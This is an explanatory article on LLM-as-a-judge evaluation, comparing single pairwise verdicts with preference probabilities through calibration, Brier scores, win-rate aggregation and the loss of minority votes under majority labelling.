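# Should LLM judges report preference probabilities or single verdicts?

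## What does an LLM judge report, and what would a preference probability mean?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that evaluates the outputs of AI systems, most often the answers of other language models. Some papers call it an autorater. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes the gap that judges fill. Human raters apply subtle criteria but do not scale. Automatic metrics such as BLEU, which counts the word sequences an answer shares with a reference text, do scale but help little when an open-ended question has no single reference answer. A judge takes its criteria from written instructions, so a new task needs only a new prompt.

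*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes judges that look at one text at a time (pointwise), two (pairwise) or many (listwise). The choice between naming a winner and giving a probability is clearest in the pairwise form, where the judge picks the better of two texts.

LLM judges are used to score benchmarks, train models and evaluate live products. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis uses them to score AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a judge assesses the quality of analysis and of presentation by comparing two submissions for the same task and returning the better one or a tie. The firm draws the judge for each comparison from a panel of three models and converts the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a judge's preferences replace human ones as the training signal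 for a new model. For live products, Langfuse, which makes software for evaluating LLM applications, supports judges that score individual operations in production traffic. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) worked with a production system at the job site Indeed that had eight judging rubrics.

### From prompt to recorded winner

To find out which of two answers is better, a developer can give an LLM judge a prompt containing the question, the two answers labeled A and B, some criteria, and an instruction to reply with one letter. For instance, Remeli and Hardt (2026) warn the judge in *Correct Looks Better* that either answer may be wrong and ask which one it is more confident in.

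The model then computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software usually keeps the most probable one. If the model assigns 0.58 to "B" and 0.42 to "A", the software outputs "B" and discards both probabilities. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) point out in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that most systems use only this text output.

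One reply is often not enough because judges show position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) asks the judge twice, once in each order, and keeps the preference only if the two replies agree. If they disagree, the software picks a winner at random. The judge may also answer that it has no preference. In the table of winners, a pair that the judge decided the same way twice looks the same as a pair decided at random.

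The table holds a verdict, which names one response as the winner and leaves out the margin. A leaderboard combines thousands of verdicts, often with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system *i* a strength θᵢ and sets the probability that *i* beats *j* at 1/(1 + exp(θⱼ − θᵢ)). This probability describes two systems over many questions rather than any particular pair of answers.

### The preference share

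The formal set-up for a probability on a single pair comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*. Let *x* stand for a question with its two responses. Draw a person *h* at random from a stated population and ask which response is better. Write Y = 1 if the person chooses B and Y = 0 if the person chooses A. Person *h* chooses B with probability p_h(x), which is 0 or 1 for someone who never wavers. The preference share is the average over the population:

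$$p^*(x) = \mathbb{E}_h[p_h(x)] = \Pr[Y = 1 \mid x]$$

When everyone has a fixed opinion, p\* is the fraction of people who prefer B. A verdict d(x) is either 0 or 1, while a preference probability p(x) is the judge's estimate of p\* and can take any value between 0 and 1. Naming B whenever p(x) is above 0.5 turns the probability into a verdict, but p(x) cannot be recovered from the verdict.

A preference probability is defined for a particular population, and the same pair of responses can have a different probability in another population. For its training and main test data, *Judging with Confidence* used votes from the model Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of people, and instructed the model to judge each time as a randomly picked persona. Six of the personas were specialists, including a "concision champion" and a seeker of nuance and depth. The seventh was an everyday user with four times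 the weight of any specialist. Different weights would give a different p\* for the same two responses.

Nobody observes p\* directly either. With *m* independent votes, the fraction for B is an unbiased estimate of p\* with variance p\*(1 − p\*)/m. If p\* is 0.7 and there are ten votes, the standard error is about 0.14, which makes it hard to tell a clear preference from an even split.

### Four meanings of "0.7 for B"

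A judge that outputs "0.7 for B" could be reporting any of these:

1. Preference share: 70% of the population prefer B.
2. Majority confidence: the judge is 70% sure that most of the population prefer B.
3. Run share: the judge picks B in 70% of repeated runs.
4. Margin: B is moderately better than A.

One pair from Li and colleagues' data shows how much these can differ. Asked "What is an anemone?", Response A describes a large, beautiful and often colourful sea creature. Response B gives the phylum and class, the anatomy and the diet. Seven of the ten persona votes went to B, so B's estimated preference share is 0.70.

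Majority confidence is higher. Someone who knew only those ten votes, and had thought every share equally likely beforehand, should be about 89% sure that more than half of the population prefer B. After 700 votes out of 1,000, that person should be almost certain, though the estimated share would still be 0.70. The run share depends on the judge's settings and could easily be 1.00, since a judge that always outputs its most probable token will pick the same response nearly every time. The margin might be 8 against 7 or 9 against 4 on a ten-point scale, with the same seven votes.

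For this pair, Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model without special training for the task, reported 0.95. That is 0.25 too high as an estimate of the share, but about right as confidence that B has the majority. It would also fit a judgment that B is clearly better, which was the conclusion of the model's written reasoning.

The prompt did little to settle which of these the model should report. It asked for the probability that response B is better, without mentioning a population, and it defined 0.5 as "similar quality" and the two ends of the scale as one response being clearly better. Those definitions describe a margin. The effect is visible in another of Li and colleagues' examples, a pair of haiku about spring. All the votes went to B, so the share was 1.00, but an untrained Gemma-2-9B called B "slightly better" and reported 0.60. That is a sensible number for a small margin and a bad one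 for a unanimous preference. (The model had also misjudged the poems. It credited both with the proper haiku form, though A has only two lines, so the wording of the prompt is probably not the whole explanation.)

Run shares are easy to mistake for population shares because both are fractions of votes. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 classify the same 774 agent transcripts eight times each, and all eight answers agreed for 91.1% of them. This shows that the judge is reproducible, but not whether people would be unanimous too. Older and smaller judges vary more. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each, and on average 13.6% of runs went against the most common outcome. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so some of those reversals may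 be due to position bias rather than chance.

The same experiment shows that run share can be very high even when the margin is very small. When the two judges scored each answer on its own, the average gap within a pair was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, on a ten-point scale. Yet on many pairs, each judge picked the same winner in nearly every run.

Preference share and majority confidence are harder to separate, because doing so requires distinguishing rater disagreement (people divide) from judge ignorance (the judge does not know how they divide). *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates the two with a small statistical model that learns from labels already collected how far to trust the judge's prediction on each item. Lail also tested whether the judge's stated confidence would reveal its ignorance, and it did not. The judge,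 OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra, read descriptions of biased three-sided dice, predicted how 100 rolls would fall, and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. Its confidence averaged 90.9 when it had no description and its predictions were far off, but only 14.8 when it had strong descriptions and its predictions were almost exact. Without a description, the judge may have been confident that even odds were the best available guess, which would be another meaning for the number.

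### Calibration, the Brier score and expected calibration error

Once it is clear what p is supposed to estimate, observed choices can test it. A judge is calibrated if, among the pairs to which it gives probability p, a fraction p of human choices go to B. For example:

- A judge reports 0.7 on ten pairs, and one randomly drawn person rates each pair.
- If seven of the ten people choose B, the judge is calibrated at 0.7.
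- If only five do, its reports there are too high by 0.2.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) provides a real case of the second kind. It compared a judge's stated probabilities with results on 490 pairs. Among pairs where the judge gave response A a probability of winning between 0.6 and 0.8, the stated probability averaged 0.69, but A won 46% of the time.

Calibration alone is a weak requirement. If software shuffles which response is called B, a judge that reports 0.5 on every pair is perfectly calibrated and useless. The Brier score catches this, because it looks at each case separately. It is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, averaged over cases, and lower is better. For a report of 0.7:

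- If the person chooses B, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09.
- If the person chooses A, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.
- If 70% of people choose B, the expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

A flat verdict for B, scored as a report of 1, would average 0.30 on the same people. In general, the expected score is p\*(1 − p\*) + (p − p\*)². The first term comes from disagreement among people, so no report can remove it. The second term is zero only when the judge reports the true share, p\*, so reporting that share gives the best expected score. This property makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

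Expected calibration error (ECE) goes back to groups. It sorts the reports into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases. With 100 pairs in two bins:

- In 60 pairs the average report is 0.9 and people choose B in 48 (80%), a gap of 0.10.
- In 40 pairs the average report is 0.6 and people choose B in 22 (55%), a gap of 0.05.
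- The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

Both scores depend on what counts as the outcome. Li and colleagues followed a common convention and scored calibration against the majority label, the option that most raters chose. If the share of raters who prefer B is exactly 0.7 for every pair in a set, the majority label is always B, so a judge that correctly reports 0.7 looks underconfident by 0.3. Scoring against majority labels therefore rewards a judge for reporting majority confidence rather than the preference share, which it would be rewarded for reporting if it were scored against individual choices.

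### The dispute

A single verdict records a pair that divides people 51 to 49 the same way as a pair that divides them 99 to 1. Li and colleagues argue that this discards the uncertainty a user would need when some errors are worse than others, and that it necessarily erases minority views. They also train judges to report the share of people who prefer each response. There is some evidence that the lost information matters even to someone who only wants the right winner. Wang and colleagues compared taking a judge's single most probable answer with averaging over its whole output distribution, and averaging was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. However, their strongest judge was GPT-4o, and the test did not cover disagreement among people, because the human ratings were either a single label or unanimous.

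Defenders of verdicts can reply that a verdict has one meaning, while a probability of 0.7 has at least four possible meanings. Verdicts are also easier to check, because they need only an answer key, while checking a predicted share of raters takes several raters per pair. Producing a probability need not be expensive, though. JEV, the hosted service that *JEV-as-a-Judge* studies, returns label probabilities and no text for about $0.04 per 1,000 judgments, compared with about $12 for GPT-6 Astra. Verdicts also work well in aggregate. Remeli and Hardt collected only binary choices from a small open model and used them to rank systems. On four of five benchmarks, this ranking ordered only 6% to 9% of system pairs differently from the ranking by true accuracy, though on the fifth the figure was 20%.

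The probabilities that LLM judges report are often unreliable. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), every model that made yes-or-no relevance judgments averaged more than 95% confidence on both its right and its wrong answers. Qi and colleagues report that token probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models and, where available, rise above 0.999 when the judge has to answer in a structured format. The newest judges' probabilities are better but still not safe to trust without checking. *JEV-as-a-Judge* required each LLM judge to return a verdict and a probability. JEV was right on 55.1% of the items where its confidence was below 0.6 and on 97.8% of those where it was 1, so its confidence clearly helps predict whether it is right. GPT-6 Astra was right on 93.1% of the difficult pairs in the benchmark JudgeBench, but it reported a confidence of 0.9 or more on a quarter of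 its errors there.

Most of this evidence, on both sides, comes from items with a single correct label, where the probability is the chance that the verdict is right. Results are discouraging for untrained judges asked to report how people divide. Lail tested one on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people labelled each pair of sentences by whether the first implies the second. The error in the judge's predicted splits was about three times the error from sampling the raters, while its stated confidence averaged above 90 out of 100.

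## Does a probability tell the user more than a verdict?

A user can turn a preference probability into a verdict by applying a threshold, but can't recover the probability from the verdict. The statistician David Blackwell built his theory of the comparison of experiments on this kind of observation in the early 1950s. If a fixed rule can turn one report into another without new information about the facts, the original is at least as useful for any decision, because someone who has it can always apply the rule and act as they would have with the second report.

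*Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes a judge's yes-or-no verdict on whether a piece of reasoning is correct as a "thresholded, one-bit degradation" of the token probability behind it. The paper leaves verdicts out of its main comparison because they create many ties when used to rank answers.

Blackwell's argument applies only when the verdict is derived from the probability it is compared with, and when the user knows how the judge's reports relate to outcomes. The first condition can fail because asking for a probability in a new prompt can change the judgment itself. In Li and colleagues' tests, Gemma-2-9B agreed with the majority label on 80.7% of pairs when the probability came from its tokens for "A" and "B", but on only 77.7% when it wrote a probability in its reply. If the second condition fails, someone who trusts an inflated 0.95 can do worse than someone who sees only "B".

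The gain from reporting a probability may also be small. Suppose that 90% of people prefer B on half of the pairs and 60% prefer B on the other half, and that the judge reports these shares exactly. Before any report, the user knows that a random person picks B 75% of the time, which leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty about that person's choice. (One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.) The verdict is "B" for every pair, so it removes none of this uncertainty. A report of 0.9 leaves 0.469 bits and a report of 0.6 leaves 0.971, or 0.720 on average, so the probability removes about 0.09 bits. The remaining 0.720 bits come from disagreement among people.

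### How accurate the probability has to be

The previous section's formula for the expected Brier score shows what an inaccurate probability costs. To derive it, suppose the judge reports q when the true share is p\*. A random person chooses B with probability p\*, which costs (1 − q)², and chooses A with probability 1 − p\*, which costs q². The expected score is therefore

$$p^*(1-q)^2 + (1-p^*)q^2 = q^2 - 2p^*q + p^*$$

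Adding and subtracting p\*² turns the right-hand side into

$$p^*(1-p^*) + (q-p^*)^2$$

For a pair with p\* = 0.7, this gives:

| Report | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| Verdict for B, read as 1 | 0.30 |
| True share, 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Bad probability, 0.2 | 0.46 |
| Verdict for A, read as 0 | 0.70 |

The true share beats the correct verdict, but the bad probability loses to it by a wide margin. A reported probability beats the correct verdict only if it is closer to the true share, p\*, than the verdict is, which here means it must fall between 0.4 and 1. Li and colleagues correctly point out that a report of 0 or 1 is always worse than the true share when people are divided, but they are comparing verdicts with a perfect probability.

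That range includes 0.45, which would imply the wrong winner. Whether 0.45 is better than a correct "B" depends on what the user needs. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the judge's distribution is calibrated, its average is the best single report under squared error, while its most likely label is the best report when only an exact match counts. So a user who just wants the likelier winner, and for whom both kinds of mistake are equally bad, loses nothing by taking the verdict.

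Reading "B" as certainty also makes verdicts look less useful than they are. In the example with shares of 0.9 and 0.6, a user with some past ratings would notice that people choose B 75% of the time after a "B" verdict, and could read the verdict as a probability of 0.75. The table compares this reading with other reports, including those of an overconfident judge that gives 0.99 for the first kind of pair and 0.95 for the second.

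| What the user goes by | Pairs at 0.9 | Pairs at 0.6 | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, read as 1 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.250 |
| Overconfident probabilities | 0.098 | 0.363 | 0.230 |
| Verdict, read as 0.75 | 0.113 | 0.263 | 0.188 |
| True shares | 0.090 | 0.240 | 0.165 |

Most of the improvement from 0.250 to 0.165 comes from interpreting the verdict sensibly. Only the last 0.0225 requires a separate probability for each pair. That figure is the variance of the shares among pairs with the same verdict, so if all those pairs had the same share, probabilities would add nothing to a sensibly interpreted verdict.

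The overconfident judge scores worse than the correctly interpreted verdict, but its reports can be corrected because people choose B more often when the report is higher. With enough labelled pairs, a developer would find that people choose B 90% of the time after a report of 0.99 and 60% of the time after 0.95. Replacing each report with its observed frequency lowers the score to 0.165. The same labels cannot split the verdicts into two groups, because every verdict is "B". Nor would they help with a judge that gave 0.99 and 0.95 at random, since people would choose B 75% of the time after either report.

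Li and colleagues report a repair of this kind, temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each reported probability by a constant fitted on held-out labels. A constant of 2, for example, changes 0.99 to 0.91. No verdict changes, because 0.5 stays at 0.5. For Gemma-2-9B, temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error from 0.129 to 0.083, and the mean squared error against the shares of persona votes from 0.116 to 0.084. Agreement with the majority label stayed at 80.74%.

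A correction works only as long as new pairs resemble the labelled pairs used to fit it. In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) regards the correction as easy to fit but hard to keep valid as the mix of prompts and writing styles changes.

### Win rates

Small differences on single pairs can add up when a developer uses thousands of them to compare two systems. Take 1,000 items on which the judge correctly reports the share of people who prefer system B's answer: 0.9 on half of them and 0.4 on the other half. There are three ways to compute B's win rate:

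- Average the probabilities: (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 0.65.
- Threshold first and average the verdicts: B wins 500 items and loses 500, so 0.50.
- Sample one verdict per item, choosing B with the reported probability: 0.65 on average.

The figures 0.65 and 0.50 measure different things. A random person shown a random item prefers B 65% of the time, while the majority prefers B on 50% of items. A developer might want either figure, but thresholded verdicts give only the second, while probabilities give both. The two can favour different systems. If the probability of preferring B is 0.45 on 600 items and 0.9 on 400, the majority prefers A on 60% of items, but people choose B 63% of the time.

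Sampling verdicts avoids this problem but adds noise. If the 1,000 items are a random sample of the questions users ask, a sampled verdict has variance 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275, so the mean of the 1,000 verdicts has a standard error of 0.015. The probabilities vary between items with variance 0.0625, so their mean has a standard error of 0.008. Matching that precision with one sampled verdict per item would take about 3,640 items.

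Estimating a win rate requires less accuracy from the judge than deciding a single pair, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Sood proves that averaging calibrated probabilities recovers the true win rate, and adds that standard errors are too small if they ignore uncertainty in the calibration. The average is still biased if the errors are larger in one direction. If an overconfident judge reported 0.99 and 0.2 instead of 0.9 and 0.4, the average would be 0.595 instead of 0.65, and verdicts sampled from those reports would also average 0.595. Thresholding is the extreme case of overconfidence, since it turns 0.9 into 1 and 0.4 into 0, for an average of 0.5.

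An early benchmark to use this approach was *AlpacaEval* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. Its first version recorded a win, a loss or a tie. Version 2.0, released in January 2024, has GPT-4 Turbo answer with a single token, uses the token's log-probabilities to compute a continuous preference, and averages these preferences into a "weighted win rate". According to the project's documentation, the switch to one token and continuous preferences surprisingly weakened the judge's bias towards long answers.

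Much of the bias survived, however, because a probability preserves the judge's biases along with its useful information. In version 2.0, the reference model's win rate against its own ordinary answers is 50% by definition, but it rose to 64% when the model was told to give as much detail as possible and fell to 23% when it was told to be concise. A separate statistical correction for length, added in March 2024, raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers, from 0.93 to 0.98.

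A recent tool keeps the margin in another way. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, present software that runs AlpacaEval and several other benchmarks. By default it asks the judge for a score from 0 to 10 for each answer and converts the two scores into a winning probability:

$$\Pr(B \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.3(s_B-s_A)}}$$

Two scores can be converted to a probability by multiplying their difference by 0.3 and applying the logistic function. Scores of 8 for B and 7 for A then give B a probability of 0.57, and scores of 9 and 4 give it 0.82. Because the constant is fixed at 0.3, this probability is the score margin on a different scale. It estimates the share of people who prefer B only if people's choices follow the same curve.

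### Averaging the distribution or taking its peak

All the calculations so far assume that the judge's probabilities contain real information. Wang and colleagues tested this assumption on four judges: GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, an open model trained for evaluation. Each judge scored the two answers separately from 1 to 9, scored both in one prompt, and, in a third setup, named the better one. In half of the prompts, the judge had to write a short explanation first.

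Wang and colleagues tested the judges on pairs from two datasets. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs with a labelled better answer, covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. They also used the 1,132 MT-Bench pairs on which the human raters were unanimous. A judge earned one point for picking the right winner and half a point for calling a tie.

They then compared the judge's most probable score (the mode) with its probability-weighted average score (the mean). Suppose a judge gives answer A a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, and gives answer B a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4. The answers tie if we compare modes, since both are 7, but A wins if we compare means, which are 7.4 for A and 6.2 for B.

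The 120 cases, of which the mean won 92, come from four judges, three ways of judging, two prompts and five groups of test items, so they overlap heavily and are not independent trials. The size of the gain also varied a lot. These are the accuracies without a written explanation:

| Judge and task | RewardBench, mode | RewardBench, mean | MT-Bench, mode | MT-Bench, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, separate scores | 84.0% | 88.0% | 80.5% | 83.2% |
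| GPT-4o, names the better | 89.7% | 90.5% | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, separate scores | 72.2% | 79.3% | 71.9% | 81.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names the better | 58.9% | 68.6% | 63.0% | 76.5% |

When a judge scores each response separately, using the mean of its score distribution instead of the mode improves accuracy mostly by breaking ties. On RewardBench, GPT-4o's two scores had the same mode for 17% of pairs. The mean was 72% accurate on those pairs, compared with 50% for the mode, since a tie counts as half correct. This accounts for about 3.7 points of the 4.0-point overall gain. Llama-3.1-8B's modes tied on 35% of pairs, and the mean was 69% accurate there. Where the modes differed, the mean and the mode were about equally accurate.

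Using a finer scale only partly substitutes for taking the mean. With 99 possible scores instead of 9, GPT-4o's modes still tied on 20% of pairs, while its means tied on only 3%, even when rounded to whole scores.

When the judge only has to name a winner, the threshold argument rules out any accuracy gain from using probabilities in a single reading, because with two options the mean and the mode always pick the same one. Probabilities can help when the judge sees the pair in both orders. Suppose it gives B a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.4 in the other. The two verdicts cancel out, but the average probability of 0.65 still favours B. In one test on RewardBench, with a tie option and written explanations, Llama-3.1-8B scored 56.7% when Wang and colleagues combined its two verdicts, and 73.1% when they averaged the two distributions and took the most likely option. Using the mean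 instead of the most likely option added only another 0.1 points, so nearly all the gain in this test came from keeping the probabilities until the two orders were combined.

Risk-averse methods mark an answer down for the chance that it is bad. One subtracts a measure of downside spread from each answer's mean score before comparing the two. On RewardBench, this raised GPT-4o from 88.0% to 88.4% and Llama-3.1-8B from 79.3% to 79.9%, but on MT-Bench it made almost no difference. A cruder method scores each answer by the first percentile of its distribution, so even a 1% chance of a low score counts. With Llama-3.1-8B on MT-Bench, this reached 79.2%, compared with 73.9% for the median and 81.5% for the mean.

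The accuracy test left out pairs on which people disagreed, so Wang and colleagues also calculated the squared error between the judge's prediction and the average human judgment for all 1,814 MT-Bench comparisons. When GPT-4o scored the responses separately, the error was 0.145 with the mode and 0.097 with the mean. However, the spread of the judge's distribution was a poor guide to human disagreement. Across the 961 comparisons with several human ratings, its rank correlation with the spread of those ratings was between 0.19 and 0.27 for GPT-4o. The correlation was not significant for Llama-3.1-8B when it named a winner.

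### Written reasoning narrows the distribution

When an LLM judge writes an explanation before its verdict, the explanation has usually settled the verdict already. When GPT-4o named the better answer on RewardBench, the average standard deviation of its judgment, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.065 without an explanation and 0.002 with one. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes the cause in the judges it examined, where the written rationale had already committed to an answer and the verdict token only repeated it. A probability of nearly 1 on that token therefore shows that the verdict is consistent with the rationale, not how close the decision was.

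This narrowing often hurts accuracy when judges give scores. With the mean, prompts without an explanation did better in 30 of 40 scoring cases. Explanations generally helped when judges named a winner, especially with the smaller judges. For GPT-4o on MT-Bench, asking for an explanation improved the verdicts but made the probabilities worse. Accuracy rose from 85.9% to 87.3%, while squared error rose from 0.101 to 0.136.

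These judges are now old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Lushtaku and colleagues note that OpenAI is retiring it. Newer evidence supports the same conclusion but comes mainly from small models. Liu and colleagues tested six open judges with 7 to 12 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B, on summaries, dialogue, reasoning and translation. Expected scores usually tracked human scores better than the most likely score did. They also trained a program to combine the six judges' outputs. Its rank correlation with human scores was 0.263 using only the most likely scores, 0.310 using only expected scores, and 0.378 using several summaries of each distribution. All of these judges scored one answer at a time, so the results are weak evidence of how well a current frontier judge can estimate the probability that one answer is preferred to another.

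In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) looked at consistency as well as accuracy. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, separate scores for two answers contradicted the direct comparison in 23.3% of pairs. Using expected scores on a finer scale cut this to 14.9%. Combining the probabilities from both answer orders cut the rate of inconsistent rankings, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, from 15.2% to 4.4%. Ties were again the main cause, since the baseline recorded a tie whenever the two orders disagreed. The finer scale probably accounts for some of the improvement in the scores.

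*TrustJudge* also proves that an expected score can separate two assessments that share the same most likely score. But expected scores lose information too. Liu and colleagues give the example of a judge split evenly between 1 and 3 and a judge certain of 2. Both have an expected score of 2, though only the first is uncertain. This problem does not arise when the judge can answer only A or B, because a single probability then describes the whole distribution, but it does arise when the judge can also answer "tie".

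### Are scores useful only for their sign?

Sood argues that a judge can rank answers well even if its scores are poor measures of their quality. If so, a score carries little real information beyond the ranking, and reporting only a verdict loses little. Sood reanalyzed 480 responses that GPT-4.1-nano had scored from 0 to 1, using GPT-5's scores as the reference. The correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.390, and 61% of the judge's scores were exactly 0.85. Sood then compared the responses in pairs, checking only which had the higher score. When the judge's scores differed, their order matched the reference 73.6% of the time.

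The contrast between those two figures is weaker than it looks. If both sets of scores were normally distributed, a judge with a correlation of 0.39 would order about 63% of pairs correctly. The actual judge scores 64.1% when ties count as half right, and reaches 73.6% only when ties are left out. The published numbers imply that about 40% of pairs were ties.

The same results contain a better argument for Sood's view. Sood fitted a curve that turns the size of the score gap into a probability, and its Brier score was 0.223 (lower is better). Ignoring the size, and treating every non-zero gap as a 73.6% chance and every tie as 50%, would score about 0.217. In this sample, the size of the gap added no predictive value beyond its sign, at least through that curve.

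This is good evidence against reading raw score gaps as measurements, but much weaker evidence against pairwise probabilities. GPT-4.1-nano scored each response alone and never compared two answers or estimated how many people would prefer one of them. The main analysis then paired responses to different prompts. The reference was another model's score, so the data don't show what share of people preferred each response. Sood's own proposal is to calibrate the judge's comparisons and average the resulting win probabilities. If the sign of a score gap has been measured to be right 73.6% of the time, that rate can be used as the probability that the higher-scored response is better.

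In a smaller test on 49 pairs with matched prompts, the judge tied 23 and got the sign right on 22 of the other 26. But 18 of those 22 involved a system built to be unhelpful, and on the remaining eight pairs the judge was right four times. The size of the gap was still informative in a way that a bare verdict would have hidden. It averaged 0.54 against the unhelpful system but only 0.02 against a clone of the original system, where the judge tied 12 of 14 pairs.

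## What does a majority vote remove, and does a probability restore it?

Suppose 100 people compare the answers of two systems, A and B, to 100 questions, and on every question 60 prefer B and 40 prefer A. The majority label is B for all 100 questions, just as it would be if all 100 people had preferred B every time.

A judge that reports preference probabilities could distinguish these two situations, but only if someone keeps the votes long enough to train or check the judge on them, which often doesn't happen.

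### Where the votes disappear

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters choose between two answers, and the developer uses their choices to fit a reward model, which scores answers in place of the raters during training. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many prominent projects reduce the votes on each pair to the majority label before fitting the model, and treat the minority votes as noise.

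This step changes which answers the model learns to favour. With enough data and a flexible enough model, a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to all the individual votes ranks answers by their Borda score, which is the average share of people who prefer an answer to a randomly drawn alternative. The same model fitted to majority labels follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many alternatives they beat. Suppose 100 people rank three answers:

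- 50 people rank X first, Y second and Z third.
- 5 people rank X first, Z second and Y third.
- 45 people rank Y first, Z second and X third.

X beats both Y and Z by 55 to 45, so it ranks first under majority labels. Y loses to X but beats Z by 95 to 5. If the developer keeps the votes, Y ranks first because its average share is 70%, against 55% for X. Majority labels therefore place X, which 45 people like least, above Y, which only 5 people like least. Keeping the votes isn't neutral either, because ranking by average share (the Borda score) can favour bland answers over distinctive ones that people either love or hate.

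Developers also discard minority votes when they check a judge against the majority human label. On the 100 questions above, a judge that always names B agrees with every majority label but with only 60% of individual choices. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) also found that, on texts coded by three people, language models generally agreed more with the majority label than with the individual coders. Higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean better labels, since the majority may have overruled a defensible minority reading.

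Ignoring non-majority labels can make a system look much better than it is. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work on classifying toxic comments, where the AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.73 once the test properly accounted for those labels. AUROC here is the chance that a classifier rates a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. Routine quality checks make the problem worse. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation practice, points out that a dataset scores higher on standard agreement statistics if its makers drop the raters or labels that diverge.

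A developer who polls nine LLM judges and keeps only the majority verdict records a 5 to 4 split the same way as a 9 to 0 one. Even the full tally would be a poor estimate of how people divide, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates that a panel of nine models provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

### When the same people lose every time

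Two very different situations can produce the same 60–40 split on all 100 questions. In one, the same 40 people prefer A every time. In the other, the dissenters change from question to question, and everyone dissents equally often. If a developer deploys system B, the results are:

| | Same 40 people dissent | Dissenters change |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels for B | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Preference share on each question | 0.60 | 0.60 |
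| Questions on which people get the answer they prefer | 100 for 60 people, 0 for the other 40 | 60 for everyone |

A judge that correctly reports 0.60 on every question restores the size of the minority, but the two columns still look the same. To tell them apart, a developer needs to know which votes came from the same person. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) makes this point about datasets that publish the percentage of raters behind each label, and recommends releasing each rater's labels, preferably anonymously.

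They also checked how evenly majority labels represented the raters in three datasets. They measured each rater's agreement with the majority label using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On the task of spotting disgust in a text, 27 of 82 raters had a kappa below 0.3. On the task of judging whether a text was positive or negative, agreement was similarly low for more than 450 of 1,481 raters.

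Some of these raters may have been careless or misunderstood the task. The sentiment dataset also provides some evidence of group differences. Average kappa was 0.42 for White raters and 0.37 for Black raters, a statistically significant difference, while differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant. The racial gap is small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which was about 0.26. So some raters are outvoted much more often than others, but in this dataset demographic group does little to predict which ones.

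### How often people disagree about AI answers

Those labels were for emotion and sentiment. The most direct evidence on preferences between AI answers comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), who obtained the individual votes behind two datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers, and could call a tie or mark a preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5, and *Diverging Preferences*, the resulting paper, infers preferences from the differences between scores. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out items with high disagreement.

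Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as divided if raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless every rater called a tie or had only a slight preference. They classed 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs as divided. Raters had significant preferences for opposite answers on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

To find out why, three of the researchers read 50 divided pairs from each dataset and recorded the causes. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a pair can have several causes.

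| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
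| Errors and made-up content in the answers | 14% | 24% |

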